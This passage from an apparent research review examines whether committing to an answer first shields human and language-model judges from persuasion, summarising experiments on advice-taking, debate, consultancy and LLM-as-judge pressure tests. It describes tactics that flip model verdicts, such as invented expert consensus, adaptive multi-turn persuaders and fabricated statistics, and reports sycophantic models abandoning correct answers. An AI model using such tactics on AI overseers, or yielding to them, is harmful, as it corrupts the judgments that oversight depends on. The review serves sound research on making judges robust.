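In the second experiment, all 77 participants saw the AI's verdict from the start. A score for the similarity of the two faces appeared either automatically or only on request. Accuracy did not differ significantly between these two conditions, whether the AI was right or wrong. People requested the score on about 13% of trials, apparently when they already doubted the verdict, and they followed the AI less often on those trials. They were less accurate on them when the AI was right, and slightly but not significantly more accurate when it was wrong.

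Only the third experiment had people record an answer first. Its 86 participants judged 40 pairs without help, 40 with the AI's advice shown at once, and 40 under a conditional procedure. In that procedure, they decided first, saw the AI's verdict only if it contradicted theirs, and then decided again. The percentages below are calculated from the paper's breakdown of responses.

| | AI right | AI wrong | Overall |
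|---|---|---|---|
| First decisions in the conditional procedure, before any advice | 89.4% | 74.4% | 88.3% |
| Final decisions in the conditional procedure | 95.7% | 62.4% | 93.2% |
| Decisions with advice shown at once | 94.0% | 71.7% | 92.3% |

Compared with showing advice immediately, the conditional procedure improved accuracy when the AI was right and reduced it when the AI was wrong. Both differences were statistically significant. Overall accuracy was slightly higher because the AI was usually right, but that difference was not significant.

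The percentages correspond to 530 cases in which a participant's first decision differed from the AI's. The AI was right in 338 of them, and participants switched to its answer 200 times, a helpful switch rate of 59%. The participant was right in the other 192 and switched to the wrong answer in 31, a harmful switch rate of 16%. Participants could evidently tell good advice from bad to some extent, even though it came without reasons. Compared with when they got the answer wrong, they were more confident when they rightly rejected the AI's advice, but not when they rightly accepted it.

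To explain why the conditional procedure did worse when the AI was wrong, Kokje and colleagues point to 66 trials on which a participant made the same mistake as the AI. On these trials, participants saw no advice and could not make a second decision. If these are excluded, the conditional procedure does better, with 84% of the remaining answers correct. But the comparison is unfair, because some people who saw the advice at once would presumably have made the same mistake unaided, and their errors are still counted.

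The first decisions are a better baseline. Before any advice, participants were right about 74% of the pairs that the AI got wrong. People who saw the wrong advice at once scored 72%, and those who decided first and then met the wrong advice as a contradiction fell to 62%. In this experiment, advice swayed people more when they decided first than when they saw it at once, so they gained more from right advice and lost more to wrong advice.

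One possible reason is that people take a message as a warning if it appears only when something is wrong. Participants never saw the AI agree with them, so the experiment can't separate the effect of answering first from the effect of hearing only about disagreements. The result for wrong advice also comes from only nine of the 120 face pairs, and those nine may have been unusual.

### Talking to an adviser after answering

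A chatbot can explain its answer and reply to questions. In *College students' metacognitive awareness of generative-AI reliance*, Ren (2026) gave 342 undergraduates at a Chinese university 24 multiple-choice tasks in reasoning, reading data and judging whether information was credible. Every student recorded an answer and a confidence rating before getting any help. One group then gave a final answer alone. A second group discussed each task with ChatGPT for up to three turns, using a model labeled GPT-5.4.

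The third group had the same kind of conversation and then had to reflect on it before giving a final answer. Reflection meant responding to three questions:

- What was the student's own reason for the answer, before relying on the AI?
- Which part of the AI's explanation rested on evidence rather than fluent wording?
- What would make the student reject the AI's recommendation?

ChatGPT recommended a wrong answer about a third of the time. Students without the reflection questions gave that wrong answer in 62.4% of these cases, compared with 39.7% for students who reflected. The questions added about 18 seconds to each task.

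All three groups answered first, so this comparison tests only the effect of reflecting after the conversation. It suggests that recording an answer first provides limited protection by itself, since the students who accepted 62.4% of the wrong recommendations had all done so. Some of them had presumably chosen the same wrong answer before they consulted ChatGPT, so 62.4% is not the rate at which students switched from correct answers to wrong ones.

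The published figures are also inconsistent. Without reflection, students' final answers matched ChatGPT's recommendation on 59% of tasks. They accepted a wrong recommendation on 21% of tasks, which leaves 38% where they accepted a right one. Even if they answered correctly every time they rejected a wrong recommendation, that would add only 13 percentage points, for a total accuracy of about 51%, but Ren reports 72.4%. In the reflection group, the same calculation gives at most 54%, while the reported accuracy is 75.1%.

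Ren assigned students to the groups at random, so reflection may well have helped, but the size of the benefit is uncertain. It is also uncertain how much, if at all, reflection made students less likely to accept right advice. Ren reports that both groups followed right advice at similarly high rates, but the figures for overall agreement with ChatGPT imply that acceptance of right advice fell from about 57% to about 51%.

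ChatGPT was also meant to help these students. It could defend a wrong answer when they questioned it, but it had no assigned side, unlike an arguer in a debate or consultancy.

### Judges who hear sustained arguments

To test whether answering first protects judges from sustained arguments, researchers would have to randomly assign judges either to answer first or to go straight to the arguments. They could then compare the groups' final accuracy, separately for arguments that defend true answers and those that defend false ones.

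The experiments by Rahman and colleagues and by Carro and colleagues both compare debate with consultancy among judges who had already given an answer. Neither included a group that skipped this step, so we can't tell from them how the judges would have done without answering first.

These experiments show that many people abandon a correct answer after recording it. About half of Rahman and colleagues' judges gave up a correct answer when the consultant opposed it, compared with 16% in Kokje and colleagues' experiment, where the AI gave a verdict without arguing for it. The tasks are very different, since people can compare two faces for themselves but can't check a medical fact by looking. Still, a gap this large is a reason not to assume that answering first will work against a skilled arguer just because it worked against a silent group.

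In consultancy, judges who were more confident in their first answer gave up fewer correct answers but also corrected fewer wrong ones. Those who rated their confidence at 70% or above gave up 27% of their correct answers and corrected 42% of their wrong ones, while those who rated it at 40% or below gave up 41% and corrected 54%. In debate, the most and least confident judges gave up nearly the same share of their correct answers (13% and 12%), but the most confident corrected only 33% of their wrong answers, compared with 62% for the least confident. We would expect this pattern if commitment makes people stick to errors, although the confident judges may have judged different claims.

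*Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) examined what happens when judges can do their own research. In this Modulo Research experiment, 106 freelancers in the United Kingdom each answered 48 two-choice questions about contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, a constructed language. For every question, participants first estimated how likely each answer was to be right. They then read an answer from OpenAI's GPT-4, revised their estimate, spent about 20 minutes researching online, and gave a final estimate. They knew that GPT-4 was usually, but not always, right. Its actual accuracy was 75%.

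Half of the participants also received GPT-4's suggestions for what to research. Everyone gave a first estimate, so this experiment also has no comparison group that skipped that step. Participants were 73% accurate with the suggestions and 74% accurate without them, no better than if they had accepted every answer GPT-4 gave.

When GPT-4 was wrong, participants became more confident in its answer after reading it, and even more confident after researching it. They moved less toward wrong answers than toward right ones, so the research was of some use. But when many of them found nothing against the AI's answer, they treated that as support for it. Recording an estimate beforehand did not prevent this.

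On average, these participants' first estimates gave the correct answer only slightly better than even odds, so they had little to protect. Wanting to be consistent can't help a judge keep a correct answer they never had, and honestly recording a guess gives them no reason to resist a confident explanation.

A first answer could still help judges decide when to rely on the AI. Recchia and colleagues reanalyzed a 2022 experiment in which Bowman and colleagues had people answer questions with help from a chatbot. People using the chatbot outscored both the chatbot alone and people working without it. On the factual questions, people sent an average of 4.5 messages when their final answer was correct and 5.6 when it was wrong. Accuracy was highest when people sent no messages.

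Recchia and colleagues suggest that people were answering for themselves when they knew the answer and deferring to the chatbot when they didn't. This strategy can be more accurate than either the person or the AI alone, even if no one judges an argument well. It works only if people recognize which answers they know, and it protects them less as the questions get harder, because people who know none of the answers will defer every time.

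Participants in Recchia and colleagues' main experiment gave their first estimate before doing any research, and began researching only after seeing GPT-4's answer. A judge who researched the question first would record a better-informed answer, and could not look for evidence to support an AI's answer they had not yet seen. Neither Rahman and colleagues nor Recchia and colleagues tested having judges research first.

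## Does answering first protect model judges?

Answering first can make a model judge harder to sway, but how much depends on what happens to the answer afterward. The protection is clearest when the judge can still see its answer and another model recommends a different one without arguing for it. Even then, one of the four models tested gained almost no protection. When someone questions the verdict in conversation, models abandon many correct answers they have just given.

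A language model's only record of earlier exchanges is the text in its input. If that text leaves out its earlier answer, the model is in much the same position as one that never answered. Experimenters can therefore remove the first answer and see what difference it made, which they can't do with people.

Researchers have studied judges that use their own answer as a reference when grading someone else's, judges that keep their answer in view while receiving advice, and judges that announce a verdict and then face a challenge to it.

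### Grading against its own answer

In reference-guided grading, which Zheng and colleagues described in 2023, a judge compares the answer it is grading with a reference answer, usually from an answer key or a stronger model. *Do Before You Judge* (Lin, Wei and colleagues, 2025) used the judge's own answer instead. Eleven models answered questions from seven datasets, then decided whether three generally weaker models had answered the same questions correctly. They graded once with step-by-step reasoning alone and once with their own earlier answer included as the reference. The paper's example prompt calls it a reference answer and doesn't mention that the judge wrote it.

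Without the reference, knowing the right answer protected judges less than we might expect. On MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions, Lin and colleagues looked at cases where the judge had answered correctly and the weaker model had not. Even strong judges such as Meta's Llama 3.1 405B scored only around 60% on these cases, though nobody pressed them to change their minds and the only argument they saw was the weaker model's worked solution. The judges also called too many answers correct on this dataset, exceeding the true share by 11 to 22 percentage points.

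Judges' grading was much more closely tied to what they knew when they had their own answer as a reference. Lin and colleagues measured the correlation between answering a question correctly and correctly grading an answer to it, controlling for whether the graded answer was right. The correlation was below 0.3 in 25 of 33 combinations of judge and dataset when judges used reasoning alone, and above 0.5 in 22 of the 33 when they also had their own answer.

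Tying a judge's verdicts more closely to its own answer helps only when that answer is right. Suppose a judge approves whatever matches its own answer and rejects everything else. It grades perfectly on questions it got right. On questions it got wrong, it rejects every correct answer and approves any answer that shares its mistake, so it grades correctly only when the other model made a different mistake. If the judge is right on 80% of questions, and the other model makes a different mistake on half of the rest, the judge's grading is 90% accurate, even though it never accepts a correct answer that differs from its own.

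On MMLU-Pro, judges that answered more than half of the questions correctly graded better when they used their own answers as a reference, while weaker judges graded worse. Lin and colleagues expect this threshold to differ between datasets, and they warn that a judge may penalize a correct answer because it differs from the judge's own wrong answer.

But judges don't always follow a reference. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) describes an experiment that replaced correct reference answers with wrong ones that contradicted what the judge had learned in training. Many judges disregarded the reference and relied on their own knowledge, and common changes to the prompt didn't stop them. This is a fault in a grader that is supposed to follow an answer key, but it would help a judge keep a correct answer. Perhaps a judge can rely on its own knowledge when a bare answer contradicts it and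 still be persuaded by a worked solution, though neither paper compares the two directly.

### Keeping the answer in view

*How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues, 2025) comes close to the randomized comparison that the studies of people and sustained arguments lack. The researchers asked models which of two latitudes was correct for a city and calculated each model's confidence from the probabilities it assigned to the two options. They then repeated the question in a second prompt, which either showed the model its first answer or blanked it out.

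The second prompt also included an adviser, described as another model with the same training data. The adviser picked the same option as the model, picked the other option, or had its answer blanked out. The prompt gave the adviser's accuracy, which ranged from 50% (chance) to 100%. The researchers made up the adviser, its answers and its accuracy. The advice contained only a choice and an accuracy figure, with no reasons for the model to weigh.

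Averaged over all three kinds of advice, Google's Gemma 3 12B changed its answer 13.1% of the time when it could see that answer and 32.5% of the time when it couldn't. When the adviser disagreed, the rates were 39.2% and 85.0%. When the adviser agreed or gave a blank answer, Gemma never changed an answer it could see. The averages imply that when the adviser's answer was blank and Gemma's own was hidden, Gemma changed its answer about 12% of the time. Some of the benefit of a visible answer is therefore that it stops the model from answering differently the second time by chance.

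Gemma also gave opposing advice far too much weight. By the Bayesian rule, a judge answering a two-option question should follow an adviser that disagrees only if the adviser's accuracy is higher than the judge's own confidence. An adviser that is right half the time should therefore have no effect. With its answer hidden, Gemma usually switched to such an adviser's answer unless it was more than 77% confident in its own. For advisers with 60% and 70% accuracy, the confidence thresholds were 92% and 96%.

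Across all levels of accuracy, when Gemma couldn't see its answer, opposing advice moved its confidence 2.58 times as far as Bayes' theorem warranted. Advice that agreed with Gemma moved it only 1.1 times as far as it should have. Gemma still overreacted when it could see its answer. After Kumaran and colleagues subtracted the boost in confidence that came from seeing the answer, Gemma reacted twice as strongly as it should have.

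They repeated the experiment with other models, using a harder version of the latitude questions for the two OpenAI models. The table shows how often each model switched answers when the adviser disagreed. For trials where the model's own answer was hidden, the last column compares its change in confidence with the Bayesian change.

| Model | Switched, own answer hidden | Switched, own answer visible | Reaction to opposing advice (1 = Bayesian) |
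|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 85.0% | 39.2% | 2.58 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 73.8% | 39.2% | 3.40 |
| GPT-4o | 87.9% | 83.8% | 2.44 |
| o1-preview | 81.8% | 36.2% | not measured |

GPT-4o is the exception. Seeing its own earlier answer lowered its switch rate by about 15 percentage points on average, but most of that drop came from trials without advice, where it changed 35.2% of hidden answers and 0.7% of visible ones. When an adviser disagreed, seeing its answer barely helped. Kumaran and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o reacts so strongly to opposition that its switch rate was close to the maximum whether its answer was visible or hidden.

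A fifth model, DeepSeek's 7B chat model, changed its answer more often when the adviser agreed (47.2%) than when the adviser disagreed (33.7%), so it couldn't use the advice sensibly. The o1-preview results rest on only 150 questions per condition. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer judges may behave differently.

Gemma 3 12B became about 21 percentage points more confident in its answer when it could see it, although the answer contained no new information. This is also an error, but it counteracts the model's overreaction to advice. After the adviser disagreed, Gemma's confidence in its first answer was 30 points too low if the answer was hidden and 9 points too high if it was visible. For the larger Gemma, the figures were 34 points too low and less than 1 point too high, because the two errors happened to offset each other almost exactly. GPT-4o's confidence was still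 25 points too low with its answer visible, so we can't count on the errors canceling in another model.

The boost depends on the model treating the visible answer as its own. When the prompt attributed that answer to another model of similar size, the difference disappeared. The model changed the answer 33.2% of the time when it was visible and 31.3% when it was hidden. In another test, using invented cities whose latitudes all appeared in the prompt, the boost remained, with the model changing its answer 17.2% of the time when it was visible and 33.2% when it was hidden. The boost therefore isn't just a preference for written text over facts recalled from training. Kumaran and colleagues conclude that models have a drive to be consistent with themselves, similar to the one psychologists have described in people.

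### Does a visible answer protect mistakes as well?

A drive for consistency should protect wrong answers along with right ones. Kumaran and colleagues don't divide their main results by whether the first answer was correct, but the totals allow an estimate of the fewest right answers a model could have lost. Gemma 3 12B gets about 75 of every 100 latitude questions right. When it couldn't see its first answers and the adviser always disagreed, it changed 85 of the 100 answers. At most about 25 of those changes could be corrections, so it must have lost at least roughly 60 of its 75 right answers.

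The model changed 39 answers when it could see them, 46 fewer than when it could not. It had only 25 mistakes to correct, so at least 21 of the 46 switches it avoided would have been harmful. If seeing its answers reduced harmful and helpful switches by the same proportion, doing so prevented about 34 harmful switches and 11 helpful ones.

There is reason to expect a better ratio than that, because Gemma was less likely to switch when it was more confident, and its confidence (calculated from probabilities, not verbalized) was a fairly good guide to its accuracy. If we picked one of its right answers and one of its wrong answers at random, the right one would have the higher confidence 88% of the time. A visible answer therefore probably protects right answers more than wrong ones, but nobody has published the separate results for right and wrong answers that would settle this for this task.

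In the closest thing to a direct test, researchers asked a model which of two two-digit numbers was even, a question so easy that the model never got it wrong. In some trials, they replaced its correct answer with the wrong one and presented that as the model's own. The model changed this planted answer 74.5% of the time, compared with 8.8% for its real answers, so it was evidently rereading the question rather than copying its supposed answer. But it still kept the planted mistake about a quarter of the time.

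A judge's real mistakes are harder for it to catch than planted ones. The model could detect from the numbers that the planted answer was wrong, but a judge that recalls a city's latitude incorrectly is likely to do so again. The trials with imaginary advisers also don't show the harm stubbornness can do. The adviser's answer was unrelated to the truth, so resisting it usually helped. A real adviser with 90% accuracy would be right in most of its disagreements with Gemma, and a judge that kept its visible answer would miss those corrections.

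### The same argument in two settings

In *Challenging the Evaluator*, Kim and Khashabi (2025) tested a stronger form of opposition than advice about a city's latitude, in which a user disputes a model's answer and gives reasons. They had a range of models answer multiple-choice questions in logic, medicine, common sense and academic subjects, with step-by-step reasoning. For each of eight models, they then found questions on which another model had disagreed with it. If the first model was wrong, they always chose an opponent that was right, so switching to the opponent's answer always either introduced an error or corrected one. Nobody had written the opposing arguments to mislead.

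The model received its opponent's full reasoning in one of two ways. In the conversational version, this reasoning came as a reply to the model's answer, as if from a user. In the side-by-side version, the model received the question and both answers in a single prompt and had to choose the more accurate answer.

| Model | Correct answers lost, side by side | Correct answers lost, user's reply | Wrong answers fixed, side by side | Wrong answers fixed, user's reply |
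|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 22.3% | 27.5% | 41.1% | 45.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | 13.4% | 23.5% | 39.7% | 49.0% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 16.3% | 20.8% | 39.7% | 48.1% |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 56.1% | 66.5% | 73.6% | 80.3% |
| GPT-4o mini | 35.7% | 26.8% | 54.5% | 46.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 43.4% | 80.3% | 69.7% | 91.6% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 25.7% | 49.6% | 55.6% | 80.6% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 35.5% | 66.7% | 71.3% | 89.1% |

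Seven of the eight models gave in more often in conversation than in a side-by-side comparison, while GPT-4o mini gave in less often. The differences for DeepSeek-V3 were small enough to be due to chance. The three Llama models gave up nearly twice as many correct answers in conversation with a user as in the side-by-side comparison.

On average, the models lost 31% of their correct answers and fixed 56% of their wrong ones side by side, compared with 45% and 66% in conversation. This gives a *d′* of about 0.6 side by side and 0.5 in conversation, so the models were only slightly worse at telling good arguments from bad ones when a user made them. The larger change was a lower switching threshold in conversation. With half of the starting answers correct, as in this experiment, accuracy rose by about 12 points side by side and 11 in conversation. At these rates, a judge that started at 80%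 accuracy and met an opposing case on every question would lose about 14 points side by side and 23 in conversation.

The model's first answer was visible in both versions, so visibility can't explain the difference. Only one version had a user present the opposing case after the model had given its answer. Kim and Khashabi interpret their results as sycophancy, a tendency to be agreeable to users that models learn from human ratings.

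The wording of the challenge mattered even more than the setting. When the researchers gave the opposing answer in neutral language, without reasons, the models dropped 16% of their correct answers. When they asserted the same answer briefly, casually and confidently, also without evidence, the models dropped 76%. The assertion also corrected 93% of wrong answers, so a confident user could usually change a model's answer whether or not the user was right.

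The models did respond somewhat to the quality of the reasoning. Kim and Khashabi had Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash rate both sides of 319 disagreements on a 25-point scale. A model's own reasoning scored an average of 2.6 points higher than the opposing case when the model kept its answer, and 0.9 points lower when it switched.

### Verdicts that are stable until challenged

Asking a judge the same question again is a poor test of how it will respond to pressure. In *Stability vs. Manipulability*, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini each compared 100 pairs of answers. Repeating the question changed 2 of the 200 verdicts, and a neutral request to reconsider changed none. When a challenger argued for the other answer, 49% of verdicts changed, and when the challenger claimed that experts disagreed, 74% changed. Most of the changes were for the worse, because most of the original verdicts were correct.

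In the counterbalanced version, the challenger's answer was chosen without regard to the judge's verdict, so about half of the challenges argued for the answer the judge had already picked. The share of verdicts that changed fell to 19.4%, or to 31.7% when the challenger claimed authority. The rate may have fallen because only half of the challenges gave the judge any reason to change.

After a challenge, judges were no more likely to favor the answer the challenger named than they were after a neutral request to reconsider. If neutral requests again changed no verdicts, about 9 of every 100 verdicts moved toward the named answer and about 11 moved away from it. Judges would then have abandoned verdicts the challenger supported about as often as verdicts the challenger opposed. Perhaps they took any challenge as a sign that they had made a mistake, regardless of its content. This doesn't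 explain why opposition succeeded so much more often in the first test, and *Stability vs. Manipulability* doesn't resolve the discrepancy.

When judges changed their verdicts, they usually wrote new justifications rather than correcting the old ones, and the old and new versions overlapped by only 23% on average. In a sequence of challenges, 10% of verdicts differed from the original after the challenger expressed doubt, and 39% differed after a claim of authority. The share fell to 19% after the challenger offered reasons, because some judges had gone back to their first verdict. When a judge switches back and forth, its final verdict depends partly on when the conversation stops.

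### Pressure that continues

*Stability vs. Manipulability* tested only two closely related judges. *Jagged Judges* tested nine more recent models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. They judged, for example, whether a response was safe, whether a text was toxic, and whether an AI had written it. After each verdict, the judge faced up to ten turns of pressure. In most conditions the pressure was scripted, ranging from mild doubt to invented claims that other reviewers disagreed. In one condition, another model tried to persuade the judge and adapted its arguments to the judge's replies.

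The headline flip rates of 25–71% under scripted pressure and 62–91% under adaptive pressure appear to be ranges across judging tasks, averaged over the nine models. The first range matches the results for the most effective scripted tactic, the invented consensus, on yes-or-no verdicts. Milder tactics changed as few as 2% of verdicts on some tasks. The tasks also consisted of borderline items. On an ordinary sample from one safety dataset, flip rates under scripted pressure were 5 to 13 percentage points lower, but the rate under adaptive pressure was about the same (70.3%, compared with 69.7% on the borderline items).

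Under most scripted pressure, the verdicts that changed did so within the first two turns. The adaptive persuader was at first no more effective than a milder script, with about 80% of verdicts unchanged after one turn, but only about half were unchanged after ten. A test with a single challenge would therefore miss most of an adaptive persuader's effect.

Resistance to random variation was again a poor predictor of resistance to pressure. Claude Opus 4.6 was the most consistent judge when the researchers repeated or trivially altered the question, changing 2% of its verdicts, but it changed 44% under sustained pressure. Initial disagreement among the nine judges was a better predictor. The more evenly they split on an item before any pressure, the more likely their verdicts were to change later. *Stability vs. Manipulability* found the same pattern with its two judges, which changed 43%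 of verdicts where they had initially agreed and 75% where they had disagreed.

The format of the verdict affected how soon judges changed it and in which direction. Under most kinds of pressure, judges changed yes-or-no verdicts on the first turn about three times as often as ratings on a five-point scale. By the tenth turn the gap had narrowed considerably, especially under the adaptive persuader (54.5% against 44.5%). Changed yes-or-no verdicts tended to become stricter, for example from "safe" to "unsafe", while changed ratings tended to become more lenient. *Jagged Judges* suggests that a rating can become more lenient one step at a time, whereas a yes-or-no verdict has to change all at once.

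Most changes were for the worse. On the five datasets with correct labels, 56–63% of the changes under scripted pressure and 70% of those under the adaptive persuader moved away from the correct label. Only 3 of 60 combinations of dataset, scale and type of pressure produced significantly more corrections than errors.

These percentages depend partly on how many verdicts were correct at first, so they don't show that judges gave up correct verdicts more readily than wrong ones. The rise to 70% is ambiguous for the same reason. The adaptive persuader may be especially good at defeating correct verdicts, or it may overturn so many verdicts of both kinds that the mix of changes approaches the mix of starting verdicts. To tell which, we would need the harmful and helpful switch rates separately.

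### Recording an answer without reopening it

A system can record a judge's answer without then discussing it. Most model judges today give one verdict and, as *Jagged Judges* notes, probably never hear an objection. Their verdicts are safe from later persuasion, but a persuasive answer can still sway them while they are grading it, as happened with Lin and colleagues' judges. The risk grows when a system lets people contest decisions. *Jagged Judges* gives the example of a content moderation appeal in which the affected person, or an AI acting for them, argues with the judge that made the ruling.

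Refusing every appeal would leave the judge's mistakes in place. Kim and Khashabi recommend that users who want to correct a model start a new session and present the disagreement as an evaluation task. An appeal could work the same way, with a fresh copy of the judge comparing the original case and the objection side by side. By their averages, this would reduce the harmful switch rate from 45% to 31%. That would be worthwhile for a judge that is usually right, even though the helpful switch rate would also fall, from 66% to 56%.

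The new session needs the reasoning behind the verdict as well as the verdict itself. Gemma was easiest to sway when it couldn't see its earlier answer, and seeing an answer attributed to another model didn't make it more resistant. A fresh judge that sees a detailed objection next to an unexplained verdict may side with the objection. In Kim and Khashabi's side-by-side comparison, both answers came with their reasoning. In Carro and colleagues' debates, models read a fixed exchange between two sides and then answered again. The stronger models gave up at most about a tenth of their correct answers.

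If the judge has to discuss its verdict, the system can limit the number of turns, since an adaptive persuader gains an advantage with each one. The system can also require the judge to identify a substantive error in its original evaluation before changing the verdict, as *Stability vs. Manipulability* proposes. The paper doesn't test this, and a judge that readily writes a new justification might invent an error just as easily. An overseer with a record of the original verdict and its reasons could at least check whether the error was there.

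## Can judges weigh an argument against their own confidence?

Judges can weigh an argument against their own confidence if they tend to be more confident when they are right than when they are wrong. People's confidence distinguishes right answers from wrong ones moderately well. Models' confidence also gives some indication of whether they are right, but when researchers asked models to state it, most became easier to persuade. Models also have difficulty judging an argument's strength, because their existing beliefs affect their assessment.

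### The confidence rule

The judge first records its answer and its confidence in that answer. The higher its confidence, the stronger an argument must be to change the answer. Few judges can estimate the likelihood ratio that the Bayesian rule requires, so a simpler version treats answers above a set confidence as final and has the judge reconsider only the rest.

Suppose a judge answers 100 questions. It is confident about 60 and gets 57 of those right. It is unsure about the other 40 and gets 20 right. When it reconsiders answers, it abandons 20% of the right ones and fixes 50% of the wrong ones.

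| Answers the judge reconsiders | Confident answers right | Unsure answers right | Total right |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57 | 20 | 77 |
| All | 47.1 | 26 | 73.1 |
| Only unsure ones | 57 | 26 | 83 |
| Only unsure ones, if confidence carries no information | 46.2 | 29.2 | 75.4 |

At these switch rates, reconsidering again breaks even when about 71% of the initial answers are right. Accuracy is well above that for the confident answers and well below it for the unsure ones. Reconsidering the confident answers would fix one or two of the three mistakes but lose 11 right answers.

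In the last row, the judge's confident and unsure answers are equally accurate, at 77%. Reconsidering any of them then makes the judge less accurate than it would have been alone. It still does better than a judge that reconsiders everything, but only because the arguer can't change most of its answers.

The rule can work even if the judge's confidence is only somewhat informative. With 77 right answers overall, the judge does better than it would alone if its confident answers are more than about 81% accurate, which puts its unsure ones below 71%. The rule can also work when the judge's stated confidence is inaccurate. A judge that claims 99% confidence when it is right 95% of the time, and 90% when it is right half the time, is badly overconfident, but a cutoff at 95% still separates its more accurate answers from its less accurate ones. Someone has to find that cutoff by testing the judge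 on questions with known answers.

The example assumes that the judge is equally easy to sway whether or not it is confident. If it already gave up only 5% of its confident right answers and fixed 20% of its confident wrong ones, it would score about 81 by reconsidering everything, and the rule would add only two points.

### How people weigh advice

Psychologists have studied a simpler version of this problem, in which people make an estimate, see someone else's, and may revise their own. Yaniv and Kleinberger (2000), in *Advice Taking in Decision Making*, found that people give advice less weight than their own opinion, a tendency called egocentric discounting. People discounted advice from both good and poor advisers, even though they could tell them apart. They also formed opinions of their advisers quickly, and advisers apparently lost a good reputation more easily than they gained one.

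Yaniv (2004), in *Receiving Other People's Advice*, measured the weight of advice as

**weight = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)**

A weight of 0 means the person ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 means they adopted it. For example, someone who guesses that the Suez Canal opened in 1905, sees the estimate 1830, and settles on 1885 gives the advice a weight of 0.27.

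That was also the average weight in Yaniv's first study, in which 30 students dated 15 historical events and saw estimates from other students. The advisers were about as accurate as the students they advised. Using the true dates, Yaniv calculated that the best weight would have averaged 0.44. Students who knew more gave advice less weight (0.20) than those who knew less (0.33). This fits the confidence rule, although Yaniv sorted the students by their accuracy, not by how sure they felt.

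A second study, with 48 people, varied how far the advice was from each person's first estimate. The better-informed half gave nearby advice a weight of 0.33 and distant advice a weight of 0.17. The less-informed half gave advice a weight of roughly 0.5 whether it was near or distant. Their errors shrank by 27%, compared with 6% for the better-informed half.

In a third study, a computer generated the advice, and half of it pointed away from the truth. The 76 participants gave somewhat more weight to the helpful advice, even though it came without reasons, but their average error barely changed.

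The students in the first study lost little accuracy by discounting advice. Yaniv calculated that adding 0.17 to every weight would have reduced their errors by only another 3–6%, a difference that chance could explain. But a judge choosing between two answers can't move part of the way toward the advice, as someone estimating a date can. It must keep its answer or switch, so a small mistake in weighing the advice can reverse the verdict.

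*A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* combined 129 datasets with 17,296 participants. On average, people moved 32% of the way toward the advice when the adviser's description suggested it would be poor, 37% when the description was neutral and 48% when it suggested the advice would be good. Whether these weights are too low depends on the adviser. *Context of advice* points out that splitting the difference with an expert gives the expert too little weight. People also make poor use of the number of opinions they receive, giving other people's opinions about the same total weight whether there are two, four or eight of them (Yaniv, 2012).

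Yaniv suggests that people discount advice because they know the reasons for their own opinion but not the adviser's. He doubts that commitment to an earlier answer explains it, because his participants answered privately, earned money for accuracy, and didn't have to justify themselves. If he is right, an argument could supply the missing reasons and so remove the protection that discounting gives a correct answer. A skilled arguer may even offer more reasons than the judge had for its own answer. This could help explain why people discount estimates given without reasons but gave up 44% of their correct answers in Carro and colleagues' consultancy sessions. Yaniv's advisers never gave reasons, so his studies can't test this idea.

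### Confidence before and after a debate

Carro and colleagues tested whether verdicts given with more confidence were more reliable, using the confidence ratings from 0 to 100 that people gave after a debate. They combined judges from the ordinary debates with others who read a debate before a group discussion. Overall, 61.3% of verdicts were correct. That rose to 74.0% when confidence was at least 75, and to 75.0% when it was at least 85.

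Only 27.6% of the verdicts met the higher cutoff, and a quarter of those were still wrong. The figures imply that the other verdicts were right about 56% of the time, so confidence was a useful guide. An overseer who accepted only the verdicts that met the cutoff would need another way to decide nearly three quarters of the questions.

Judges gave these ratings after hearing the arguments, so the ratings help an overseer decide which final verdicts to trust, but not which answers to protect from persuasion. An arguer can also influence the ratings. In consultancy, where judges hear only one side, they became more confident without becoming more accurate, so filtering verdicts by confidence might not work there.

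The confidence rule depends on ratings made before the debate. Carro and colleagues split the judges into more and less confident groups at three different cutoffs. The less confident judges gained 3.8 to 4.6 percentage points more accuracy from the debate than the more confident judges did, but chance could explain the difference at every cutoff. Even a reliable difference of this kind wouldn't justify shielding confident judges from arguments, because it would mean that they gain less accuracy by listening, not that they lose any.

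Confidence can also settle disagreements between judges. When Carro and colleagues combined people's post-debate verdicts by majority vote, the groups were 62.5% accurate. Giving confident judges more weight raised this to 65.3%.

### Asking models to state their confidence

Psychologists have found that people who repeatedly express an attitude become more resistant to persuasion. Huang, Kwak and An (2026), in *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?*, tested whether stating a confidence score would have the same effect on language models.

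The test used six models and yes-or-no questions from three datasets, covering general facts (BoolQ), medical research (PubMedQA) and implicit hate speech (LatentHatred). To exclude ambiguous questions, it included only the 1,236 that GPT-4o answered with at least 95% confidence, calculated from its output probabilities. The tested models may have been less sure of these answers than GPT-4o was.

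GPT-4o then wrote messages defending the wrong answers with repetition, logic, claims of credibility or emotional appeals. Each model received up to four messages. Six variations each added another tactic, such as an authoritative source, made-up statistics, or a system prompt that described the model as having low self-esteem.

After each message, the researchers asked the model the original question again and read its answer from the probabilities of "yes" and "no". They kept this check out of the conversation so that it couldn't affect later turns. This method can detect a change of answer even when the model's reply appears to reject the argument.

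The resistance score was 100 minus the percentage of questions that a model first got right and then got wrong within four messages. With no added tactics and no confidence ratings, average scores ranged from 71.7 for GPT-4o mini to 3.5 for Llama 3.2-3B. Larger models weren't always more resistant. Qwen 2.5-7B scored 49.3, and the version with ten times as many parameters scored 32.5.

The researchers then repeated the experiment but had the models rate their confidence from 0 to 5 with each answer. Average resistance fell in 12 of the 18 combinations of model and dataset. The exceptions included Llama 3.2-3B on all three datasets and Mistral 7B on two. In these five cases, the models had scored below 9 without confidence ratings or added tactics, so they had little resistance to lose. On the third dataset, LatentHatred, Mistral started at 45.5 and its average resistance fell.

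Huang and colleagues also report average scores on questions that each model had already given up at least once.

| Model | Resistance without a confidence score | Resistance with a confidence score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 60.1 | 46.0 |
| Qwen 2.5-7B | 39.2 | 19.4 |
| Mistral 7B | 35.7 | 27.2 |
| Qwen 2.5-72B | 33.1 | 21.6 |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 13.1 | 11.4 |
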